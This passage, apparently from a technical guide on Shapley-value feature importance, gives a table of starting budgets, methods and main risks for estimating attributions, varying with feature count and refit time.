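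The table gives starting points based on these results. The budgets are rough, and whether to continue should depend on the standard errors from a first run. Times are for a single machine, at 0.2 seconds per subset value in the fast rows and one minute in the slow rows.

| Features | Time per subset value | Method | Starting budget | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Up to a few seconds | Enumeration | All subsets, at most 1,024 | Overlooking the test-set error because there is no sampling error |
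| Up to 10 | A minute or more | Enumeration on several machines, or ShaplEIG on one | All subsets, or about 10 per feature with ShaplEIG | Noisy refits, which ShaplEIG has to model |
| 11–15 | Up to 0.2 seconds | Enumeration | 2,048–32,768 (7 minutes to 2 hours) | Bias in SAGE from cutting background rows to save time |
| 11–15 | A minute or more | Paired kernel regression | 40 per feature (7–10 hours) | Training settings that suit only the full model |
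| 16–50 | Up to 0.2 seconds | Paired kernel regression, then OddSHAP on the same values | 100 per feature (5–17 minutes) | High-order interactions, especially with AUC or accuracy |
| 16–50 | A minute or more | Paired kernel regression on several machines | 40 per feature (11–33 hours of computing) | Too much sampling error to rank the minor features |
| Over 50 | Up to 0.2 seconds | Paired kernel regression, then OddSHAP on the same values | 100 per feature (17 minutes or more) | Ranking many small attributions that another test set would reorder |
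| Over 50 | A minute or more | Grouping into at most 15 groups, then the method for that number | As for that number of features | Attributions that depend on the grouping |
| Any number, least-squares refits | About 0.0001 seconds | Enumeration up to about 20 features, then reversed pairs of orders | All subsets (under 2 minutes for 20 features), then thousands of orders | A shortcut that works only for squared-error metrics |
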